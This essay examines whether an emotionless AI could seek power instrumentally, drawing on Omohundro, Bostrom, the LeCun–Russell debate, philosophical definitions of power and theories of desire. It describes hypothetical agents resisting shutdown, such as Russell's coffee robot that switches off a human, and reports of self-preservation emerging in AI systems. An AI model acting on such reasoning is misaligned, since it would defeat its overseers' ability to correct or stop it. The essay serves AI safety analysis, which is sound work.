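# Can AI Without Emotions Seek Power? How Instrumental Power-Seeking Is Defined Without Feelings

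## Why do some people say a machine without feelings cannot want power?

Instrumental power-seeking means choosing an action because the power it brings serves some other goal. Power here is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and a person can gain it without ruling anyone, for example by learning to read or saving money. Since about 2008, a number of researchers have argued that capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would tend to seek power for this reason, almost whatever their designers built them to do. Other researchers, some equally eminent, think this argument wrongly treats machines like people. They point out that ambition and the urge to dominate evolved in animals, and that machines have no such history. Many people add that a machine has no feelings, such as fear of death or enjoyment of command, so talk of what it "wants" is a figure of speech.

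### The objection

In its strongest form, the argument is that people want power because of how they evolved. Ancestors who rose in their group ate better, mated more and left more descendants, so natural selection favored a desire to rise and the feelings that sustain it. A program has no such ancestors. Its makers can make it extremely good at solving problems, but that skill does not determine which problems it tries to solve. Anyone who predicts that the program will want to rule therefore has to explain where that desire would come from, and intelligence alone does not explain it.

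Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from something other than intelligence. In their account, intelligence is tied to survival goals in animals because natural selection favoured it only where it helped them survive and breed. AI has no such history, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

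Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and they add that the people who seek high office are rarely the smartest. Their evidence covers only a few species and includes no measurements, but it makes it plausible that intelligence alone does not create the drive that male elephants have. The article's subtitle goes further and claims that AI has no survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. That doesn't follow, because self-protective behaviour might also arise without evolution.

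The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a version of the same argument four years earlier, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015). He argues that fears of an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributes the existence of despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He also finds it telling that so few people who predict doom imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems and with no wish to annihilate anyone. Another essay in the same collection, *I Think, Therefore AI* by the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2015), makes the kind of prediction Pinker criticizes, that thinking machines will be "ambitious, hungry for power", like us.

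Pinker also considers the worry that a machine might pursue one of its programmed goals, such as getting energy, so effectively that it sacrifices others, such as human safety. He answers that engineers will build in safeguards with the same common sense they applied to food processors and table saws, and that AI progresses so slowly that they will have plenty of time. He wrote this in 2015, and AI has since progressed faster than he assumed.

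Neither version depends on machines having no feelings. The Scientific American article argues that a *sentient* AI would not want to take over the world. Pinker describes motivation as a kind of feedback and control, which a machine can have, and treats subjective experience as a separate, unsolved puzzle. So the popular objection that a machine without feelings cannot want anything claims more than its best-known scientific advocates do. They deny only that a machine would want power unless somebody built that want into it.

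### The reply: power as a means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had given the standard reply before either piece appeared. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and said he did not care what the goal was or whether the system ran on neural networks or theorem provers. His example was a robot whose goal is to play chess. It can't play when it is off, so it would give a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off. It also has reason to gather space, time, energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process. This reasoning does not assume that the robot has emotions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew followed the argument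 easily, but that when he first lectured on the subject, people in the audience stood up red in the face to dispute it.

Some of the disagreement came from Omohundro's wording. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the talk, he compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, which made it easy to accuse him of reading human psychology into a machine. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warns that "drive" suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet many people with very different aims do it because not doing it causes trouble for nearly all of those aims.

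Bostrom's argument has two parts, and his opponents already accept the first, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on a beach and calculating the decimals of pi. Pinker makes a similar point when he calls goals extraneous to intelligence. Bostrom opens by warning against reading human passions into machines. He borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about old magazine covers on which bug-eyed monsters carry off women in torn dresses. The artists wrongly assumed that aliens would share their own tastes.

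People disagree about the second part, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom discusses staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi can calculate more of them with more computers. It also has a reason to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because the calculation stops if it doesn't survive.

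*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Dutch research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, raises a better objection than the one about testosterone. A chess program searches only among chess moves, and its goal has meaning only within that space. More computing power will give it better moves but will never lead it to guard its off switch, because guarding the switch is not a chess move. This is right for an ordinary chess program. But the argument from usefulness applies only to a system that can act in the world where its off switch is and can predict what its actions will lead to. Omohundro includes both conditions in his definition when he speaks of taking actions in the world. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the kind of system people build.

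### The robot that fetches coffee

In September 2019, LeCun posted a link to the Scientific American article on Facebook. The argument in the comments is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In it, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, gave a toy example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the same environment has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best way to fetch the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

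The coffee-fetching robot is an agent, a system that selects actions according to how well they serve a goal. Fetching coffee is its final goal, and staying on is an instrumental goal. A programmer represents the final goal with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the environment. For example, the rule might assign one to the state in which the coffee arrives and zero to every other state. It includes no term for the robot's survival or for people.

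Russell called his example a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment using states, actions and transition probabilities. The states here might be "robot in the kitchen", "robot at the table with the coffee", "robot off" and "human off". For every state and action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state, including the chance that the human reaches the switch first. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

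A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy obtains the most reward possible. Since chance plays a part, "most" has to mean most on average. The general name for such an average is expected utility: take the value of each possible outcome of an option, weight it by its probability, and add up. There is also the matter of when the reward comes. The discount rate, a number from 0 to 1 written γ, sets how much later reward counts; near 1, the distant future counts almost fully. (Economists often use the term the other way round, and so does Bostrom, for whom a *high* discount rate discourages investment in the future.)

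This explains the robot's behaviour. Some of the ways the errand can go end with the robot off and no coffee. Pressing the button removes those outcomes and loses no reward, because the reward function puts no value on the human, so the average goes up. Russell's "however small" holds only if pressing the button doesn't reduce the reward in any other way. If pressing it takes a moment and γ is below 1, the delay loses more reward than removing a tiny enough risk would gain. Even so, a system can have a reason to disable someone without feeling anything.

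Omohundro uses a theorem from economics to argue that a real machine would tend to resemble this ideal calculator. According to the theorem, an agent must either behave as if it maximised expected utility or be vulnerable to losses that bring it no benefit. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving in circles and wasting fuel. A machine able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. Bostrom is more cautious. He argues that an agent that never expects to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and that removing them takes effort.

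### What LeCun, Zador and Bengio answered

LeCun replied that he fully understood the argument but thought it relevant only to a fantasy world where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines would give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people too, but people build cars with brakes. He also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on, and you can turn it off.

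He is right about Russell's robot, since its reward ends with the delivery. It is less clear whether he is right about limited goals in general. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine keeps checking if doing so has no downside and it has no better option.

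On safeguards, Russell answered that people already build powerful systems with the wrong objective, and he cited social media companies that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that several years before. Russell thought this proved his point, since the company had evidently started with the wrong objective, but LeCun drew the opposite conclusion because the company had noticed and changed it. Both readings are fair, and which one applies to more capable machines depends on whether people can still correct the objective. LeCun expected that they could, because he thought a machine's objective would be much easier to modify than a person's. He also thought a specialised police machine would beat a rogue general one every time, though that addresses only whether a power-seeking system would succeed, not whether a system would seek power.

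LeCun does address the mechanism when he writes that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he asks, why don't orangutans dominate each other? This objection doesn't apply to Russell's model, where pressing the button is worth exactly as much to the robot as the coffee it secures, so there is no separate drive that could be weak or strong. Orangutans are also poor evidence, because an animal that lives alone has little to gain from ruling others, and an instrumental account would therefore also predict that they don't dominate each other. LeCun's claim could still turn out to be true of systems that learn by trial and error, which may fall far short of the optimal policy.

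Zador questioned whether killing the human would be optimal, since real humans would retaliate or build protector robots. He argued that a robot powerful enough not to worry about this would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is valid but unnatural. Russell replied that his result holds under the conditions he had stated, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. I think this is the most revealing part of the thread, because the force field, Zador's harmless alternative to killing people, is itself a way for the robot to gain power.

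Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, tried to mediate. He summarized the dispute as a question of whether people can close the gap between the objectives they write and the outcomes they want. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He also raised a danger the others had mostly passed over, that someone might unleash a dangerous system out of greed for power.

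### Three different claims

LeCun and Zador deny that a machine would have a built-in drive to dominate. Russell argues that disabling a human can be a useful step toward a goal as ordinary as getting coffee. These claims are compatible, but for long stretches of the thread each side defends its own as though that refuted the other's. A more productive debate would have specified a realistic environment and the goals a machine in it might plausibly have, then asked how likely it is that seeking power is optimal there, or that a machine learns to do it in training. Zador came near this when he guessed that the scenarios in which killing everyone is optimal form close to "a set of measure 0", but killing all humans is only a small part of what seeking power can mean.

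The thread mixes three separate claims. The first is that a machine without feelings *can* seek power. A single clear example is enough to establish this, and Russell's robot is one, provided it makes sense to say that something without feelings has a goal.

A toy example alone can't support the much larger claim that machines *probably will* seek power. That claim depends on which goals people build in or training produces, what an agent must give up to gain power, and how closely trained systems approach optimal policies. Bostrom himself accepts that an agent may often gain too little from expansion to justify it if it lacks an easy way to acquire resources or faces rivals of similar strength. LeCun's safeguards, if they work, would also make power-seeking rare, though still possible.

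That machines will seek power *over people* is a further claim. Power over others is the ability to make them do or undergo what they otherwise would not. A robot that charges its battery or learns a shorter route to the kitchen gains power without taking anything from anyone. Russell's robot acts against a person because the only obstacle he placed between it and the coffee is a human with a switch. Bostrom expects such conflicts more widely because people might threaten a machine's plans and are made of resources it could use. Whether these reasons apply to a particular machine depends on its situation, and he says that a machine calculating pi might cooperate for as long as cooperation yields more decimals.

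LeCun and Bengio have since come to disagree on the more basic question of whether to give AI systems goals at all. Bengio told the World Economic Forum (2026) that AIs now "have goals that we did not put in". Fortune (2026) describes his remedy as a core model with no agenda, only the ability to make honest predictions. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares such a model to the laws of physics, which have no preference for one state of the world over another. If the model has no final goal, it has no reason to seek power. The hard part will be keeping it free of goals once people build agents on top of it.

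LeCun wants machines that plan, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes a system with a model of how the world responds to actions. The user specifies a target state, and the system works out a sequence of interventions to reach it. A pure language model does no such search. The design LeCun favours is therefore closer to Russell's coffee robot than to the chatbots he criticises, and its safety depends heavily on how people specify the targets and limits. He also does not now picture it as emotionless. The Decoder reports that he defines emotions as the "anticipation of outcomes", which a planner of this kind would have in a functional sense, whether or not it felt anything.

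AI systems may also develop self-preservation by a route that hardly came up in 2019. Bengio said in a World Economic Forum interview that evolution made people want to survive, and that it is "kind of surprising" to see the same thing starting in AI systems. One reason he suggested is pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict vast amounts of mostly human writing. If that is right, a machine could pick up the habits of evolved creatures from what they wrote, without going through natural selection itself.

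## What is power, apart from the wish to dominate?

Zador and LeCun were thinking of power over others when they denied that a machine would want power. Omohundro's argument was about energy and matter, which an agent can gather without ruling anyone. Philosophers and social scientists have argued over this ambiguity for centuries and have produced several rival definitions. None of the main definitions mentions a feeling, but some require that whoever has power wants or intends something, and those are the ones that might rule out a machine.

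### The main definitions

In the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". He counts strength, eloquence, riches, friends, reputation and even luck as power. Some of these help a man get more of the same, so Hobbes compares power to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

Hobbes brings in feelings only when he explains why people want power. In the next chapter, he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He says people seek more power because they can't secure what they already have without it, and not always because they hope for greater delight or can't be content with a moderate amount. He gives the same reason for kings making laws at home and wars abroad. Hobbes was describing instrumental power-seeking more than 350 years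 before Omohundro wrote about his chess robot.

Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as "the production of intended effects". If two people want similar things, and one gets everything the other gets and more, that person has more power. But such comparisons often fail. Suppose two artists both want to paint well and be rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich. Russell thought there was no way to tell which of them had more power.

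Other writers define power as prevailing over people. The sociologist Max Weber, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957) does not mention will. Under it, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who sends traffic left when it would have gone straight therefore has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right does not, because they would do it anyway.

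Dahl turned this into a formula. Let w be something A does and x something B might do. The amount of A's power over B, for that action and that response, is

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

He imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The formula doesn't include A's feelings, and Dahl explicitly says that it doesn't depend on A's intent either. If a father asks his son to mow the lawn, and the request reliably makes the boy go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed at home, M is still not zero. It is negative if the response being measured is staying at home.

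The political theorist Steven Lukes thought that Dahl looked only at the more visible cases of power. Lukes argued that someone can also have power by shaping what other people want, so that they never think of resisting. In 1974 he described the idea common to his view and Dahl's as A affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. This definition requires B to have interests but doesn't depend on A's state of mind.

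Other writers start from what an agent can do. Abizadeh reports in *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) that Peter Morriss sees power as a capacity "to effect outcomes". Alvin Goldman, in *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), connects it with getting what one wants. AI researchers have mostly adopted the "dispositional" view, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes this view from Sattarov.

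| Account | What power is | Must the holder want or intend anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Present means to a future apparent good | Yes, something must look good to the holder |
| Bertrand Russell | Producing intended effects | Yes, the effects |
| Weber | Carrying out one's will despite resistance | Yes |
| Dahl | Getting B to do what B otherwise would not | No |
| Lukes (1974) | Affecting B against B's interests | No |
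| Morriss | A capacity to effect outcomes | No |
| Goldman | Getting what one wants | Yes |
| Sattarov, as Turner and colleagues use him | The ability to achieve a range of goals | No, possible goals are enough |

Whether a "yes" in the last column excludes a machine depends on what wanting and intending are. The accounts of Hobbes, Bertrand Russell, Weber and Goldman exclude a machine that feels nothing if wanting requires feeling, but not if wanting depends only on how a system selects its actions.

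### Having power and using it

A monarch still has power while she is asleep, just as a licensed driver can still drive when her car is in the garage. If the monarch isn't dreaming, she enjoys nothing, fears nothing and gives no orders, but her ministers would obey her if she woke up and gave one.

Bertrand Russell's wording makes power depend on producing effects, and a sleeping person produces few. Read strictly, it implies that the monarch loses power every night, except where servants are still carrying out the previous day's orders. Dahl's definition handles the case better. He separates the base of someone's power, such as a president's veto, from the means of using it, such as a threat to veto. The base is inert until someone uses it, but under his definition A's power over B depends on what B would do if A acted, and there is an answer to that even while A is asleep. In his later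 work, Lukes also describes power as "a potentiality that may never be actualized".

A definition of power is too broad if it treats being able to acquire power as already having it. In *Power, time, and cost*, Goldman discusses Braybrooke's objection that, on Goldman's analysis, Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate a Chief Justice some thirty years later. Braybrooke replied that Nixon had at most the ability to acquire that power. The difference matters for power-seeking because an agent that seeks power is trying to move from being able to acquire it to having it.

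The opposite mistake is to infer power from success. *Power and luck*, an essay Lukes co-wrote, discusses the Taliban, whose luck lasted only while their interests were consistent enough with those of the United States. The essay also discusses Keith Dowding's definition of power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in certain preferences. By this definition, someone who succeeds only because everyone else happens to want the same thing has little power.

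The example of the sleeping monarch shows that a person can have power without feeling anything at the time. But she will have feelings again when she wakes, so the example doesn't show that something that never feels anything could have power.

### Power to and power over

Theorists contrast "power over" other agents with "power to", the ability to bring something about. A landlord who can evict a tenant has power over the tenant. Four neighbours who carry a piano upstairs have the power to move it, and none of them needs power over the others.

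Hobbes used the word both ways. Abizadeh points out that eleven years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes had written that power is simply the excess of one man's power above another's, since equal and opposed powers destroy each other. Abizadeh argues that "power to" is the basic notion. He thinks theorists reduce all social power to "power over" because they confuse it with the ability to overcome resistance, and that they forget how much people achieve with help. On his analysis, an agent's social power is the capacity to bring about certain outcomes in a given setting, with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty, as in the case of the piano, where nobody resists.

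Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disagree. They hold that "power to" and "power over" are different concepts and should not be united. In 1974 Lukes objected that talk of "power to" hides conflict, which people who study power care about most. He later came to treat "power over" as one kind of ability among others.

If he was right to change his mind, Zador and LeCun's point about dominance is weaker, because a machine could seek power over people for the same reason it might seek a longer arm. The definition doesn't show how often that would happen, and Lukes's old worry is still reasonable. Someone who hears only that a machine "seeks the ability to achieve goals" may not notice that other people could lose something.

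Money gives you the power to do things, such as take a train, and power over people, such as an employee who can't afford to lose the job. Hobbes thought riches were power only when joined with generosity, because generosity brings friends and servants, while a rich miser attracts envy and has nobody to defend him. The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as something people own in larger or smaller amounts, because she saw it as a relation. Money partly supports her view, since a banknote buys things only because other people accept it.

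Physical restraint removes "power to", the ability to act. Someone tied to a chair can't cook, travel or fetch help, whatever she wants. The person who tied her up has "power over" her, but she would be just as helpless if she were pinned under a fallen tree, which has no power over anyone.

### A firm and a chess program

Almost everyone would agree that a large firm has power, and theorists say that groups can hold power without asking whether the group itself enjoys it. Hobbes thought the greatest human power was the combined power of many people, united by consent in one person "natural or civil". Dahl allows A and B to be groups, offices or governments. The translation of Weber in Who Rules America's *Studying power* has the phrase "a man or a number of men".

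A sceptic can answer that the firm's aims come from its directors and shareholders, who have feelings. That seems right, but the firm still shows that a powerful thing need not have feelings of its own. It doesn't show that power could exist without any feelings behind it, because people with feelings make the firm's decisions.

The chess program has no such people inside it, though people wrote it and someone started the game. It can bring about checkmate, so it has a capacity to effect outcomes. It also scores high on Dahl's formula. If it puts a human opponent in check, he will almost certainly make a move that ends the check, and without the check he would probably have done something else, so M is close to 1.

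Dahl would not have accepted this result, because he limited his definition to relations among human beings. He thought humans would give social theorists enough to study, a reason unrelated to emotion. Without that limit, though, the formula is too broad. A traffic light gets drivers to stop who would otherwise have kept going, but hardly anyone would call it powerful. We would say that the city has the power and uses the light. *The Technological Construction of Social Power* (Brey, 2007) likewise treats technology as something that people and groups use to build and maintain power over one another. Dahl's formula therefore lacks a way to tell an agent from its tool, which the other definitions provide by referring to wants and intentions.

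Hobbes might have accepted that a machine can have power. He opens *Leviathan* by asking why we may not say that all automata, "engines that move themselves by springs and wheels", have an artificial life. But a machine could have an artificial life without wanting anything, and his definition of power still requires that something in the future appear good to its holder.

On the dispositional view, the chess program has very little power because it can win, lose or draw a game but can't achieve anything outside it. If the same program had a bank account, an internet connection and the ability to plan how to use them, it would have far more power, without any change in what it feels.

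### Whose goals count?

A monk who wants only to stay in his cell and pray can still do everything he wants if someone locks the door. If someone gives him a million pounds, he is no better able to pray. But the lock greatly reduces his ability to achieve the many other aims he might have had, and the money greatly increases it.

Turner and colleagues use money and physical restraint as their own examples. They mean power in the second sense, and their measure, POWER, is an average over many possible goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) explains why that sense is the useful one for predicting what a machine will do. In ordinary speech, power can mean the ability to get what you want, but if you want to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals, your measure of its power can't depend on them.

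Power, in the sense of being able to achieve many possible goals, belongs to a position as much as to whoever occupies it. We can ask how many different things someone could do from the driver's seat of a car without asking what the driver wants, or whether there is a driver at all. Having this kind of power therefore requires no wants, but seeking it as a means does, because the power has to serve some goal.

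### Is it true by definition that power is useful?

If power is the ability to achieve goals, it may seem empty to say that power is useful to an agent with goals. Joseph Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, says that power is useful "almost by definition". J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), thinks this is a problem. If we define power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then more power is always useful, but only in the way that free birthday candles are, since you can always leave them in the drawer. We don't conclude from this that future robots will collect birthday candles, so the definition alone doesn't show that they will seek power.

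Gallow adds that this kind of power depends on the agent's goals. If we don't know a machine's goals, we don't know what its power would look like, and we have no reason to assume that more power for the machine means less for humanity. Defining power as having more options avoids the tautology, but then the claim may be false. More options take longer to compare, and people sometimes prefer a short list chosen by someone else. Having more options than your neighbours can also make them resent you.

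Tarsney replies that his basic results are elementary but still informative. He also notes that Gallow is concerned with power relative to an agent's actual ends, while his own definitions concern the range of outcomes an agent could bring about, whatever it wants. Suppose an agent can keep its present position or try for a stronger one, at the risk of ending up worse off. Tarsney's results imply that if the stronger position would improve the agent's prospects whatever its goal, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will try for it, provided the risk is small enough.

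Suppose, for example, that a machine has a 50% chance of achieving its goal with its present resources and would have a 60% chance with more, but no chance if it tries to get more and fails. If the risk of that failure is p, trying gives it an overall chance of (1 − p) × 0.6, which is greater than 0.5 when p is below one in six. So the machine should accept a 10% risk of failure but refuse a 20% risk.

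This also helps with the birthday candles. Candles add a few options, but an agent would take a risk for them only if its goals involved candles. Most agents would take some risk to get money because it helps with so many goals, though Tarsney admits that saying it helps with *every* goal is an idealisation. He also admits that few real choices fit his simplest definitions, because most open up some possibilities and close off others.

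The reply doesn't answer another of Gallow's arguments. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he would probably fail. Something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. When people say that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain power, they often show that power is worth having and then assume that it is worth pursuing. Tarsney's result is consistent with Gallow's point, since it shows only that an agent will accept a small enough risk, and for a particular agent "small enough" might be very small.

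Some people have told Gallow that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligent machine. He answers that a cost is just something you don't want, so they are assuming something about the machine's desires. That answer seems a little too quick, because wasted time and failed attempts get in the way of many goals, and a more capable machine would waste less time and fail less often.

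## Can something have goals if it feels nothing?

When Gallow says that a cost is just something you don't want, he assumes that somebody wants things. Hobbes, Bertrand Russell, Weber and Goldman assume the same when they define power. If wanting requires feeling, a machine that feels nothing has no goals for its power to serve. Wanting doesn't require feeling on the most widely held theory of desire, though it does on some rival theories. Several well-known critics also deny, for reasons that have little to do with feeling, that machines have goals of their own.

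### What it takes to want something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Nora, who wants a cup of tea. She will probably make one, enjoys the thought of it, thinks having it is a good idea and often finds herself thinking about it. The entry surveys theories that disagree about which of these facts makes it true that she wants tea.

The most popular theory of desire defines it as a tendency to act. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, but then a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. On a better version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. Nora, who wants tea, will go to the kitchen if she thinks the tea is there and to the shop if she thinks it isn't. Russell's coffee robot has the same sort of disposition. The definition doesn't mention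 feeling, though you can dispute whether the robot's predictions are beliefs.

Dennis Stampe found a counterexample even to the better version. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may get nervous and serve exactly that way, without wanting to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by adding that a desire has the function of producing action, which a nervous belief doesn't have. Parts of a machine can have functions too, since designers or training put them there to do something. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) describes an account on which a state is a desire because of the role it plays together with belief, whatever it feels like.

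David Hume held in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act, so some passion always has to. But he thought that some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are calm and "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". A father who gets up at five for twenty years to pay for his children's schooling may feel nothing in particular on most of those mornings. Hume's calm passions still produce a little emotion, so he wasn't describing a creature with goals and no feelings. But if a strong motive can come with very faint feeling, it is less plausible that the feeling supplies the motive.

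Pleasure-based theories of desire give the least support to the idea that an unfeeling machine could have desires. On these theories, to desire something is to be disposed to enjoy it when it seems to be so and to dislike it when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends a theory of this kind. He argues that no state can be about anything without consciousness, so a desire for something requires consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states closest to desire. He also imagines creatures that can't act but still feel pleased or displeased, and thinks they would have desires. Carolyn Morillo argues from neuroscience. She identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine in the brain's reward system. Because this release, together with belief, causes action, she concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure.

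Strawson's imaginary creatures show at most that something can want without acting, not that acting toward a goal requires pleasure. His case against machines therefore depends on the claim that consciousness is necessary for a state to be about anything. Some evidence conflicts with Morillo's identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that rats without working reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and that some drugs give pleasure without acting through that system. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, most philosophers explain pleasure as an experience that you want to have or to continue. If they are right, explaining desire through pleasure is circular.

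Other philosophers hold that to want something is to believe it good, or for it to appear good to you. Hobbes's definition of power, with its "apparent good", fits the second version. A machine might satisfy the first if believing something good only means ranking it above the alternatives. The second seems harder for a machine to satisfy, because appearing good to someone sounds like an experience. Rats are a problem for both versions, because they seem to want to get away from cats but probably don't represent anything as good. An end also doesn't have to be good for an agent to pursue it competently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will start it. When he presses it, he takes the right means to his end.

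Fred Dretske and Timothy Schroeder connect desire with learning. On Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This theory most easily allows for desires in machines, since even a creature that was by nature unable to move or feel could have them. It is also the least intuitive theory, because the creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to get them. A machine that had desires only in this sense wouldn't necessarily do anything, including seek power.

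Other theories of desire require no single feature. David Lewis and Donald Davidson held, in different ways, that a creature has a desire if it has enough of the features we associate with desires. An unfeeling machine would lack some of these features, and "enough" is too vague to settle whether it could have desires.

Wanting something as a means raises fewer difficulties than wanting it for its own sake. A creature that already wants one thing for its own sake only has to work out, consciously or not, that a second thing would make the first more likely. So if a machine can have a final goal, it can also have power as an instrumental goal without any further kind of mental state.

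### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does, so we don't have to look inside it to find out whether it has goals. You work out what it ought to believe in its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever gets it what it wants. If you leave your queen undefended, for example, you can be fairly sure that a chess program will take it, though nobody can predict the program's next move by tracing the currents in the chip.

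Dennett doesn't count a stone as having goals, because assuming that it wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what we can learn about it from physics. Dung, who builds on Dennett, says something similar about a pocket calculator in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. It calculates, but it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state, so nothing is gained by saying that it aims at correct answers. A chess program, by contrast, pursues the win from a huge variety of positions, whatever its opponent does. Dung adds that this pattern in its behaviour is real whether or not anyone uses it to make predictions.

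A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is a harder case, because it does just what a thing would do if it wanted to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example against an attempt to turn Dennett's idea into mathematics, because the attempt considers only what a thing actually does. They propose considering what it would do if things were different. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and let the water through.

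### Would it act differently?

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

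(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70,

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will head left. It will also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse has to be "aware" of the change, but this doesn't bring experience back in. It is enough that the mouse can adjust after repeated trials.

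They can also tell what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer has any effect on whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means. (Whether a system seeks *power* as a means is harder to test.)

A thermostat fails the test. When it is set to 20 degrees and the room is colder than that, it turns on a heater. If the heater is replaced with a cooler and the room is at 17 degrees, the thermostat turns on the cooler and the temperature falls to 15. The thermostat leaves the cooler on because 15 is still below 20. Its thermometer registers the fall, but the thermostat cannot change how it operates the switch in response. Its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat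 alone.

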